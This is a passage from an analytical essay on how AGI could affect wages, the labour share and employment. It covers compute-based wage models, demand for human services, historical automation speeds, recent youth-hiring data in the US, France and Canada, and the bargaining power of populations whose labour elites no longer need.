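People who do supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than this formula gives. If an hour of a musician's time cost more than the compute that could replace it, someone would automate the work.

The negotiator's wage stops rising but does not fall to zero. Once machines can relieve every bottleneck, doubling the compute roughly doubles output, so the value of one unit of compute settles at a constant level. The economy can then grow a hundredfold while she still earns $20 an hour. The labour share, the fraction of national income paid for human work, shrinks towards zero, and almost all income goes to the owners of compute.

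Restrepo's most debatable assumption is that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist with the skills of the world's best, available at any hour and never tired, and doubts that many patients would insist on a person. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025) replies that no amount of compute could replace an athlete, because spectators care about human struggle, but adds that the economy could keep growing without automating sport. Athletes would keep their jobs, but this would do little for the labour share unless people spent a large part of their income watching them.

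### How human and machine computing compare

Restrepo's model gives an upper limit for the labour share after AGI:

labour share ≤ human compute ÷ (machine compute + human compute)

Human compute here means the compute it would take to replace everyone's work. Restrepo approximates it with estimates of the brain's computing power, which range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. For eight billion people, the total is between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷. Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at 10²¹.

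That last figure is out of date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips running at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million of Nvidia's H100 processors. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, which gives a total of about 1.6 × 10²², sixteen times Restrepo's figure. Human brains together still had between 500 and 500,000 times as much capacity. The formula therefore allows a labour share of more than 99 percent, so it does not yet impose a practical limit.

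The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would match the combined computing power of all human brains between 2031 and 2037. Labour could then receive at most half of all income, and two years later at most a tenth. But Epoch AI reports that spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and doubts that compute can keep growing so fast unless AI transforms the economy. Thompson and colleagues note that processors' performance per dollar improved 48 percent a year in the decade after 1994 but only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013.

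The brain is also a poor guide to how much compute a job needs. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) points out that a computer does a sum in one operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. If AI could do a typical job with a thousandth of the brain's compute, the crossover would come about six years earlier. In the long run, none of this changes the result much. Restrepo cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would leave people with less than one part in 10²⁶ of all income.

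Restrepo argues that this would not make human skills obsolete, because employers would still pay for them, but that people would lose their importance to the economy. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse. In a world with AGI and abundant compute, Restrepo writes, "we would not be missed".

### What comparative advantage leaves open

Ricardo argued that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is worse at making everything. This principle, comparative advantage, applies to horses and tractors as well as to countries. People might therefore expect to keep some kinds of work while AI specialises in the rest.

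Restrepo explains why this does not follow. Suppose a tiny country trades with a huge one, and the tiny country is relatively good at making wine. Even if it makes nothing but wine, it cannot make enough for everybody, so the huge country makes wine too. The huge country's costs then set the price the tiny country gets for its wine. People are in the tiny country's position. The negotiator specialises in negotiating, but computers negotiate too, and their costs determine her wage.

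She does gain from the trade. The economist Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), compares people in such a world to Italians, who earn more than they would if they were the only people on Earth. But the rest of the world still earns far more in total.

This reasoning does not depend on what a person needs to live on. If a computer needed only 5 units of compute to negotiate, instead of 50, the human negotiator would earn at most $2 an hour in that job, whatever her rent. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any given level. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, contrasts that possibility with the optimism most economists draw from two centuries of rising wages.

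Restrepo nevertheless proves that, under certain conditions, workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. He does this by imagining a zone where nobody uses AI.

1. Suppose total wages were 100 before AGI and have since fallen to 80.
2. Move a representative 1 percent of workers into the zone, where they work as people did before. They produce 1, because a hundredth of the old workforce can produce a hundredth of the old output.
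3. The rest of the economy loses what those workers were producing there. In a competitive market this equals their pay, which is 0.8.
4. Total output has therefore risen by 0.2. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so this is impossible, and wages cannot have fallen to 80.

The proof concerns total wages, so some workers could still lose while others gain. It also assumes that people and compute are the only scarce things in the economy. Suppose land is scarce too, and that before AGI workers earned 100 in wages and landowners 20 in rent. After AGI, wages fall to 80, while AI firms' demand for land for data centres and solar panels triples rents to 60. A zone with 1 percent of the workers and land would produce 1.2, but setting it up would cost the rest of the economy 0.8 for the workers and 0.6 for the land, or 1.4 in total. Since the zone would cost more than it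 produces, the proof no longer rules out the fall in wages.

Restrepo acknowledges this gap and replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents combined still could not fall. In the example, they rise from 120 to 140. But a tenant who owns no land gets only a share of the 80 in wages and has to pay the higher rent out of it.

Even without scarce land, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because Restrepo's proof compares full automation with an earlier economy that has no computing at all. Thompson and colleagues object that today's workers already benefit from partial automation and might not be better off under full automation.

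### How wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh study that second step. They divide jobs into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or recognising an expression on a student's face, and rank these by how much computing a machine needs for them. Automation starts with the simplest tasks and works upwards. The outcome depends largely on whether the ranking has a top. If it has none, some tasks always remain for people. But the brain's computing power is finite, which suggests that there is a top, and machines would eventually reach it.

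The history of new jobs doesn't settle which is right. Korinek and Suh argue that new occupations mostly recombine old tasks. Someone who writes instructions for an AI system decides what result they want, reads the output and judges whether to try again, all of which people did long before such systems existed. So a long list of new job titles, like the one Autor and colleagues studied, is compatible with a fixed set of underlying tasks that machines could one day do in full.

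Wages may rise for a long time before machines can do every task. When machines take over some tasks, total output grows, and workers move to tasks that only people can do, where their work is scarce and valuable. But the same number of workers must then share fewer tasks. When machines do 80 percent of tasks, each remaining task has five times as many workers as it had at the start, and at 90 percent it has ten times as many. Eventually this crowding lowers wages more than the growth in output raises them.

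In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour. Wages climb steeply until machines do about 80 percent of tasks, then soon fall by about 85 percent, even though machines still can't do every task. Someone looking only at wages would have had no more warning of that fall than someone counting American farm horses in 1918 had of the horses' decline.

Korinek and Suh also simulated four paths for automation:

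| Path | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They keep rising, while output grows by about 2 percent a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are over |
| AGI in 5 years | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
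| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard tasks remains | They collapse, then grow again from around year 9 |

Wages recover in the last case because investment continues. As machines become more plentiful, workers who can do the remaining tasks become scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation, which makes workers less scarce.

Scarce natural resources can determine the outcome of that race. Korinek and Suh reran the business-as-usual path with a fixed supply of a resource such as minerals, which received 10 percent of income. Wages peaked after about 10 years, and after 25 years workers were no longer scarcer than machines, even though there were still unlimited tasks for people. Automating research has the opposite effect, since faster technical progress can raise wages along with everything else. Korinek and Suh expect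 both effects to matter but did not combine them in one model.

The collapse is consistent with Restrepo's proof. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage under full automation equals the wage with no automation at all. Machines have made workers much more productive than they were before automation, and workers could lose that whole gain without falling below the minimum that Restrepo guarantees.

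Restrepo also finds that the path of wages depends on what holds automation back. If it is a shortage of compute, machines take over gradually and total wages rise throughout. If it is a lack of know-how, each breakthrough can cut some workers' pay very quickly. A group's pay is certain to fall once machines can do the last task that only its members could do, because they then have no other task to move to.

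### Work that customers want a person to do

Imas doubts that computing power can replace people as easily as Restrepo assumes, and gives Starbucks as one example. Machines have been able to make its drinks for years, and the company tried running its cafes with more automation and fewer staff. It then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each store, because customers liked handwritten notes on their cups and somewhere comfortable to sit.

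Imas expects such work to grow as AI makes other things cheap. People will have more money left over, as they did when food became cheap, and will spend more of it in the relational sector. Imas argues that they will not quickly get all they want from that sector, partly because people want things that others cannot have. In an experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that some others, chosen at random, would be barred from getting it.

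In a second experiment, with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. They bid 44 percent more for a human-made print when it was the only copy than when there were many. For an AI-made print, the increase was only 21 percent. Imas concludes that people regard anything AI makes as easy to reproduce, however few copies exist. He described the result more strongly in a 2026 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying the number of copies made no difference to the price of AI prints.

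The percentages measure how much more people valued a single copy than a mass-produced one, not how much extra they pay for human work. If mass-produced prints by a person and an AI each sold for $100, the single copies would be worth $144 and $121. But the percentages don't show what either kind of print sold for. Imas told Patel that people valued the single human print much more highly than the single AI print. Even so, a preference for unique art by people is weak evidence about nursing or childcare, where people rarely seek exclusivity.

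A larger experiment found no preference for human work. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, recruited 1,025 Americans to design or buy simple computer games. The designers told an AI coding agent how to improve a basic game. For comparison, another AI system wrote a single set of instructions for the same agent, with no chance to test the result. Buyers then stated how much they would pay to play the improved game instead of the basic one, knowing they might really have to pay.

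In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. A later group of designers included professional game developers and graphic artists, and their games also sold for less than the AI's. Buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did, which is not a meaningful difference. Learning that their money would go to the human designer did not change buyers' offers meaningfully either.

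Before seeing the AI's work, amateur designers predicted that their own games would sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professional designers predicted 17 cents more. They changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game. Conlon and Schwardmann worry that workers this confident will not retrain in time.

The games took minutes to make and about a minute to play, and buyers never met the designers. The human designers relied on AI to write the code, so the experiment tested whether buyers cared about human direction, not whether they wanted something handmade. The result is evidence against a large market for human-directed media, but it provides little evidence about demand for a tutor whom a family has known for years.

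What people say about human work can also differ from what they do. Martin Abel, an economist at Bowdoin College, found that readers rated a story lower when it was labeled as AI-written but were willing to pay just as much for it, even the 36 percent who said they valued human writing more. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) cites studies in which labels showing human origin raised what people would pay, but only for particular goods, such as handmade products and art. It lists no direct evidence that human work in general becomes a luxury.

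### Would a preference for people be enough?

Trammell's Forethought essay shows that even a mild preference for human services could, in principle, keep the labour share high. It gives a person's satisfaction as:

10 × (1 − e^−machine goods) + (1 − e^−human services)

Here machine goods can provide up to 10 points of satisfaction and human services only 1. But someone with 5 units of machine goods already has 9.93 points from them, and doubling the amount adds less than 0.07, while a first unit of human services adds 0.63. As machine goods become more plentiful, people therefore spend more of their income on human services, and the labour share rises towards 100 percent.

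Trammell does not expect this to happen, mainly because inventors keep raising the maximum of 10. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Today people spend almost nothing on singers, because they can buy cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. AI may invent such goods faster than people ever did.

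Human services also take up the customer's time. A free ticket to a mediocre play takes up an evening, which becomes more valuable as the alternatives improve. Trammell gives the example of a free horse ride, which few people would choose over a car once the novelty had worn off. Human services also compete with other things that stay scarce, such as minerals and unspoilt beaches. Mining alone accounts for 1.2 percent of American national income, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation account for less than 0.6 percent.

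Imas replies that performers are the wrong comparison, because many ordinary jobs are partly relational. A doctor fills in insurance forms, calls drug companies and talks to patients. AI might do everything except deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient, and patients might pay more for a person to do those things. Education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, and the richest fifth of households spend especially heavily on them.

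The 50 million figure overstates how many jobs a preference for people could protect. A hotel guest may enjoy talking to the receptionist but never meet the person who cleans the room. Hotels employ cleaners because machines do the job badly or expensively, so cleaners' jobs would be no safer than any others. If AI took over a doctor's paperwork, one doctor could also see more patients, and clinics might need fewer doctors unless people wanted longer or more frequent appointments. Imas told Patel that nobody has the data to settle this, since it would require asking customers what they would pay to keep a person in each part of each job.

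Imas and Trammell disagree less than it first appears. Imas accepts that the labour share may fall and claims only that it will remain substantial. Trammell thinks it will probably approach zero, but expects human services to slow the fall. The Mongolian example is a good reason not to expect today's tastes to last for centuries, but it is a weaker guide to the next few decades, when many people may still want a human nurse.

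### Who would have the money?

A preference for human service creates jobs only if the people who prefer it can pay for it. Most households now pay for restaurants and childcare out of their wages. In Restrepo's scenario, most income goes to the owners of compute, and that ownership is already concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

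People could still earn money by serving one another, but as Patel points out, some of it would leave this human economy whenever they bought machine-made goods. Suppose the owners of compute spend $10 of every $100 they receive on human services, and the workers they pay spend half their earnings on one another's services and half on machine-made goods. The first $10 leads to another $5 of spending on human services, then $2.50, and so on, for a total of $20 in wages. The labour share would then be 20 ÷ 120, or about 17 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent today. If the owners spent only $1 of every $100 on human services, it would be about 2 percent.

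The owners' choices are hard to predict. Imas notes that billionaires already pay for handmade clothes and specially prepared meals. But an owner has time for only so many meals and lessons, so spending on personal attention may not keep pace with a fortune that doubles every few years. Trammell expects some of the very rich to compete over the size of their investments instead, which would create almost no work for people once machines could build other machines.

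Imas acknowledges that demand could collapse, and the economy could even shrink, if displaced workers had no money and the owners already had everything they wanted. The relational sector would make this less likely, because people tire of status and exclusivity more slowly than of ordinary goods. Governments could also share out the income from compute, so that many more people could buy human services. Imas is less hopeful about poorer countries that depend on exporting standardised goods to richer ones, because they could lose that trade before they had enough wealthy customers of their own.

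### Physical and licensed work

People may keep some jobs for a while because machines remain too expensive. Walking across uneven ground seems easy to a person but takes a machine a lot of computing, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. A roofer might therefore keep working longer than an accountant. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do, such as checking products by eye. The study estimated that people would remain cheaper for many of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

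Driving shows how such a refuge can shrink. It is physical work, and taxi drivers generally need a licence, yet Trammell observed in March 2026 that many passengers already preferred Waymo's driverless cars to a ride with a human driver. These cars do only part of a driver's job, since they do not carry bags to the door, so in the comparison with horses they are closer to the early railways. A machine that could also carry the bags, mend the roof and clean the hotel room would be more like the later tractors.

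Physical workers could lose income before such a machine exists. If AI replaced accountants and programmers first, many of them would look for work as drivers, carers and builders. Some would lack the strength or training, but the rest would compete with the people already in those jobs. In Korinek and Suh's model, this kind of crowding makes wages collapse while there are still tasks that no machine can do. Occupations that can absorb the few percent of workers displaced by one invention may not be able to absorb half the workforce without a steep fall in pay.

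Laws and customs can protect jobs even where machines would be cheaper. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there were enough of them, wages could keep growing even after full automation became technically possible. But the protection could weaken. If AI judges proved fairer and more consistent than human ones, defendants might start asking for them, and governments would find it harder to justify insisting on human judges.

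A licence also limits who may do a job without ensuring that the job needs many people. A law might require a qualified engineer to approve every bridge, but one engineer could approve designs from AI systems that had replaced a hundred colleagues. To protect those hundred jobs, the law would have to restrict what AI may do. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation this way could raise wages considerably, but that society would give up a growing share of its potential output each year the restriction lasted.

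## Is AI displacing people faster than earlier technologies did?

When automation is slow enough, an occupation can shrink without anyone losing a job, because older workers retire and young people choose other careers.

Suppose an occupation has 4,000 workers, their careers last 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, so 100 retire each year. If employers stop recruiting, the occupation will halve in 20 years without any dismissals. To halve in five years, it would have to lose 2,000 workers, but only 500 would retire in that time. Employers would have to dismiss the other 1,500, or three-quarters of those who leave.

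| Time taken to halve | Workers who retire | Workers dismissed | Dismissals as a share of departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2,000 | 0 | 0 percent |
| 10 years | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 percent |
| 5 years | 500 | 1,500 | 75 percent |
| 2 years | 200 | 1,800 | 90 percent |

In practice, some workers also quit for other jobs, which reduces dismissals. But they need another employer who is hiring, so quitting prevents the fewest dismissals when many occupations are shrinking at once.

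When an occupation declines slowly, workers' jobs are better protected than their pay, as happened with the handloom weavers. A gradual national change can also be sudden locally. The United States took decades to switch to dial telephones, but most cities switched all at once.

### How quickly earlier machines spread

*The jobs apocalypse: a (very) short history*, published in The Economist on 14 May 2026, concluded that no technology had ever spread fast enough to put large numbers of people out of work for long. Between the 1760s and the 1780s, James Watt made steam engines efficient enough to power factories. Yet in 1830 Britain was using only about 160,000 horsepower of steam, roughly what 1,000 modern cars can produce.

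Tractors also took a long time to change the workforce. Farming employed about 41 percent of American workers in 1900, 16 percent in 1945 and 4 percent in 1970, according to government figures in QOSHE's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* (2026). Even after 1945, when the decline was fastest, farming's share took 25 years to fall by three-quarters. If farms had hired nobody in those years, retirement alone would have removed about five-eighths of their workers. The total workforce was also growing, so the number of farm workers fell less steeply than their share. Much of the decline could therefore have come from farmers retiring and their children choosing other work.

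The Economist's broadest evidence comes from a 2012 paper by the Northwestern University economist Robert Gordon. He found that since 1300, output per person in the world's most advanced economy has never grown by more than about 2.5 percent a year. Other countries have sometimes grown faster, but only while catching up with a richer one.

This ceiling happens to match the rate at which people retire after 40-year careers. If output per worker rises by 2.5 percent a year and customers buy no more than before, employers need about 2.5 percent fewer workers each year, and about that many retire. If output per worker rose by 5 percent a year, employers would need to dismiss people unless customers bought more.

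However, Gordon's figure is an average for a whole economy, and one occupation can vanish while the average rises slowly. The figure also covers seven centuries in which people had to invent, build and install everything themselves. If AI did much of that work, growth might no longer have the same limit.

Rapid change does not always harm workers. In the mid-twentieth century, America grew at Gordon's maximum rate, and workers at times moved between industries and occupations more than twice as fast as they do now. According to The Economist, many people remember those years fondly because wages and opportunities were growing.

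### Did machines cause Engels' pause?

British real wages barely rose in the half-century to 1840, a period known as Engels' pause, while factory owners made large profits. The economic historian Robert Allen, who named the period, argues that new machinery increased the demand for capital, so profits took a larger share of national income. Wages caught up only after decades of investment had given workers more equipment. If Allen is right, a technology can make a country richer for two generations before most of its workers benefit.

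Critics doubt that machines held wages back. The Economist points out that wages had grown no faster in the half-century before 1790, and that steam power was still too rare to have transformed the economy. Britain's population was also growing quickly, and the historian Tony Wrigley thought it a "truly remarkable achievement" that workers' purchasing power grew at all.

The critics' case depends partly on which prices are used to measure wages. If a mill worker's wage stays the same while cloth gets cheaper and bread gets more expensive, her wage buys more cloth but less bread. Historians usually compare wages with the prices of things workers bought, which included increasingly expensive food. Wages grew faster when compared with the prices of goods made in Britain. This suggests that the average employer was not keeping all the gains from new machinery, though that would not have helped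 a family that spent most of its income on food.

The critics' account is little reassurance about AI. If steam spread too slowly to affect most wages before 1840, Engels' pause is not evidence of how workers fare when a technology spreads quickly. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts called the Industrial Revolution "not a template" for technology that raises productivity while greatly reducing labour's share of income.

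### Why AI could spread faster, and why it might not

Farmers could adopt tractors only as fast as factories built them. Once a company has trained an AI model, it can run another copy on any suitable computer within minutes, although the supply of chips limits how many copies can run at once.

One AI model can also do work in many occupations. Displaced hand spinners could turn to weaving for a time because the power loom came later. A new version of a model may be better at bookkeeping, translation and customer service all at once, so people who leave one of these jobs may find the others shrinking too.

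AI may also speed up its own development, since it already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. In Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment worries that AI could learn new work faster than displaced people can retrain.

However, organisations tend to change more slowly than inventors expect. Many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have digitised them, as Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab points out in *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (Oman Observer, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times). Firms have to redesign their work, satisfy regulators and win over reluctant managers. They are also cautious about removing the person who signs off on a computer's work, because mistakes could then do more harm. Automating physical work also requires building robots, which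 adds another delay.

Businesses have nevertheless taken up AI quickly. In early 2026, little more than three years after the release of ChatGPT, 67 percent of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI, according to a survey of some 7,000 firms by the Banque de France, the French central bank (Genre and Parpais 2026). Among firms with 500 or more employees, the figure was above 80 percent.

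But only 31 percent of the firms using AI had seen any gain in productivity, or about one in five of all firms. Thirty-eight percent said the main obstacle to using AI more was a lack of uses for it. Some of the firms counted as users were only experimenting.

The French firms expect larger gains over the next three years, along with a moderate fall in employment. Genre and Parpais also report that the firms do not expect to cut their prices much. Cheaper goods were one of the main ways earlier machines created jobs. If prices stay the same, the gains will go to the firms' owners or their remaining staff, and new jobs will depend on how those people spend the money.

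### What has happened to jobs so far

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. Its main sample includes only firms with records for the whole period from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up.

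They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. From 2022 to 2026, their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19 percent fewer young workers in 2026 than if they had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

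The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to quit or lose their jobs. Molly Kinder, who studies AI at the Brookings Institution, describes in the Oman Observer's article how hiring can fall without anyone losing a job. She used to hire students and recent graduates to do basic research, and now finds that an AI model can do it.

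An occupation that shrinks by attrition would start to change in this way, but employers have only reduced their hiring of young people, not stopped it. Almost everyone who was between 22 and 25 in November 2022 was over 25 by June 2026. If the exposed occupations had stopped hiring young people, they would now have hardly any workers aged 22 to 25, yet they still have 89 for every 100 they had before.

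The effect on total employment would also be small at first. If 2.5 percent of an occupation's workers retire each year and employers replace four-fifths of them, the occupation shrinks by only 0.5 percent a year. Such a change could easily go unnoticed in national statistics for several years.

Young women who might have become telephone operators mostly found other work, but it is less clear that young Americans are doing so now. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2 percent because growth in occupations less exposed to AI did not quite make up for the decline in more exposed ones. Employment in every older age group grew. But the sample covers only some of ADP's clients, so it would miss young people who found jobs with other employers.

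### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly had Claude carry out tasks for them, with no similar decline where users mainly had it help with their own work. High interest rates could explain a general fall in hiring, but they would not obviously produce this difference between occupations.

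*Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) reports another possible explanation, that working from home makes firms less willing to hire young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adjusting for how common remote work is in each occupation. In a version of the sample going back to 2018, the adjustment reduced the employment gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to 15, so remote work seems to explain only a little of the gap.

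Education is a bigger difficulty. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to about 9 points, and the evidence that it was not due to chance became weak. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, who were already struggling before ChatGPT appeared. Alternatively, AI may hurt graduates because it is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

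There are other reasons for caution. Employment in the more and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, though the difference had roughly returned to its earlier level by late 2022. The recent gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

Exposure itself has no agreed definition. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures and found that they differed most for jobs often considered at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. *‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that measures of what AI could do show higher exposure than measures of what people use it for. Still, the American gap appears with several measures.

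### France and Canada

*Generative AI*, published by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues in October 2026, reported a similar pattern in France. It combined official records of hiring and departures with the Banque de France's survey of AI use. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed. The fall in exposed occupations amounts to about 75,000 permanent hires a year, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*.

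That does not mean 75,000 fewer jobs, because young people also left permanent jobs less often. Departures fell by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations. Suppose a group of firms used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100. With these changes, they would hire 72 and lose 77, leaving them with five fewer young workers after a year rather than 28. Total employment was not clearly different between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

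Slower turnover still harms people looking for their first permanent job. It may also sustain itself, because workers who see few vacancies stay in their jobs, and their employers then have fewer posts to fill.

Canadian evidence gives less reason to blame AI. The Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not occupations were exposed to AI. It could not separate any effect of AI from the effects of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* notes that Canadian firms have been hiring less regardless of exposure to AI, and that almost 90 percent of firms adopting AI report no change in their number of employees. According to MoneySense's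 *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*, a later Statistics Canada study also found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring.

The results from the three countries are compatible, because a general slowdown could be reducing hiring in all of them while AI reduces it further in some occupations. In France, the 7.5 percent fall in the least exposed occupations supports the idea of a general slowdown, and the much larger fall in exposed occupations supports an additional effect from AI. The Canadian results suggest that AI's effect may be small or may vary between countries.

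Some workers have also lost existing jobs. DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economic department, reports that the first redundancies attributable to AI have come mainly in finance and information technology. But so far nothing in the national figures resembles the job losses among telephone operators when a city switched to dial. AI's abilities and use have grown very quickly, but it has not yet displaced people faster than the most disruptive earlier machines did.

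### What forecasters expect

A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, published in spring 2026, covered 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. All three groups expected significant progress in AI and thought that faster progress would mean lower employment, according to Wilkins in *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*.

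The economists gave a 47 percent chance to moderate progress by 2030, in which AI could complete complex projects with some oversight. They gave a 14 percent chance to rapid progress, in which AI could do years of research in days and act as independently as a chief executive. The 14 percent estimate may now be too low, given AI's progress in mathematics since then.

Even with rapid progress, the economists expected only a limited effect on work by 2030. They thought the share of American adults working or looking for work might fall from about 61.9 percent at the time to 59.3 percent, a loss of about one in 24 people in the labour force. With 40-year careers, one in eight would retire over five years, so retirement could in principle absorb a loss of that size if it were spread evenly across occupations. The figure does not count people who lose their jobs and keep looking for new ones,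 so unemployment could add to it.

These economists therefore assumed that AI could become capable of replacing many people without employers replacing them immediately. Forecasters who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about how quickly firms will use it. Transformer compares two very different forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, while Goldman Sachs expected it to rise by about half a percentage point during the transition.

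More economists now take seriously the possibility that AI will displace people faster than earlier technologies did. In July 2026, over 200 of them, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in much less time. One signatory was Daron Acemoglu, who had estimated in late 2024 that AI would take over or greatly assist only about 5 percent of jobs within a decade.

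The Economist suggests that if AI were displacing workers on an unprecedented scale, American output per person should be growing faster than Gordon's 2.5 percent, while real wages grew slowly and profits jumped. Many industries would also be cutting large numbers of jobs.

The change might not be gradual. Almost all of the routine jobs that America has lost disappeared during recessions, when weak firms closed and others had to cut costs. An employer that is now hiring fewer graduates might also dismiss experienced staff if its sales fell. The low rate of dismissals since 2022 is therefore only weak evidence of what firms with capable AI systems would do in the next recession.

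## What happens to people whom the powerful no longer need?

People who cannot find work can still live well if those who control the wealth support them. Suppose that people still run governments and own AI systems that do what their owners want. These rulers and owners could easily afford to support everyone. It is less clear that they would, because in the past the powerful often made concessions to people whose work, taxes or obedience they needed.

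### How rulers came to make concessions

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly (1985) compares early European governments to protection rackets. To defeat their rivals, kings needed soldiers, food and money, which they took from the people they ruled. Where people resisted hard enough, rulers offered guarantees of rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies. These concessions limited later rulers too, because a king who broke the agreement could lose the loans, services and expertise he relied on.

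Wars made rulers more dependent on their subjects. Tilly notes that Britain's taxes grew from 15 to 24 percent of national income while it was fighting Napoleon. No government could collect that much for long unless most people earned a living and were willing to pay.

Tilly contrasts these states with many that became independent in the twentieth century. The United States, the Soviet Union and other powers supplied their armies with weapons and expertise in exchange for commodities or an alliance. Their rulers therefore had less need to bargain with their populations, and the army often became stronger than every other institution. A government that bought automated weapons could be in a similar position. It would have to satisfy the company or country that supplied them, but not the families of its soldiers. Tilly admits that the essay offers almost no evidence, so it is better read as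 a hypothesis about why rights appeared where they did.

### How much will an elite concede?

A simple calculation shows how AI could affect such bargains. Suppose a small elite would lose 60 units of wealth in a successful revolt, that a revolt has a 30 percent chance of succeeding, and that strikes would cost another 12. If concessions would prevent both, the elite should be willing to give up as much as it expects to lose without them:

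most it will concede = (chance of successful revolt × loss from revolt) + loss from strikes

That comes to 0.3 × 60 + 12 = 30. Now suppose machines replace workers, soldiers and police. Strikes no longer hurt the elite, and the chance of a successful revolt falls to 2 percent, so the elite will concede at most 0.02 × 60 = 1.2.

Automating only the work or only the security forces has a smaller effect:

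| | People do the work | Machines do the work |
|---|---|---|
| People staff the army and police | 30 | 18 |
| Machines staff the army and police | 13.2 | 1.2 |

These figures are upper limits, because repression may be cheaper than concessions. When machines do the work but people staff the police, the elite would otherwise concede up to 18. If spending 5 on extra police cut the chance of a successful revolt from 30 to 10 percent, the elite's expected loss would fall to 6. Repression would cost the elite 11 in total, so it would refuse any demand above that.

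The size of the concession also depends on the elite's wealth. If AI made the elite a hundred times richer, a successful revolt would cost it 6,000, and it would be worth conceding 120 to avoid even a 2 percent chance of one. People could then receive four times as much as before, although the elite would be giving up only 2 percent of what it stood to lose instead of half. That would be relative disempowerment with rising living standards. But if the chance of a successful revolt also fell a hundredfold, to 0.02 percent, the concession would fall back to 1.2.

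### Why elites gave votes instead of promises

The calculation gives the size of a concession but not its form. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why nineteenth-century elites gave poorer men the vote, knowing those men would use it to tax them. Paying the poor to stay quiet would have cost less, since the elite could have stopped paying once the danger had passed.

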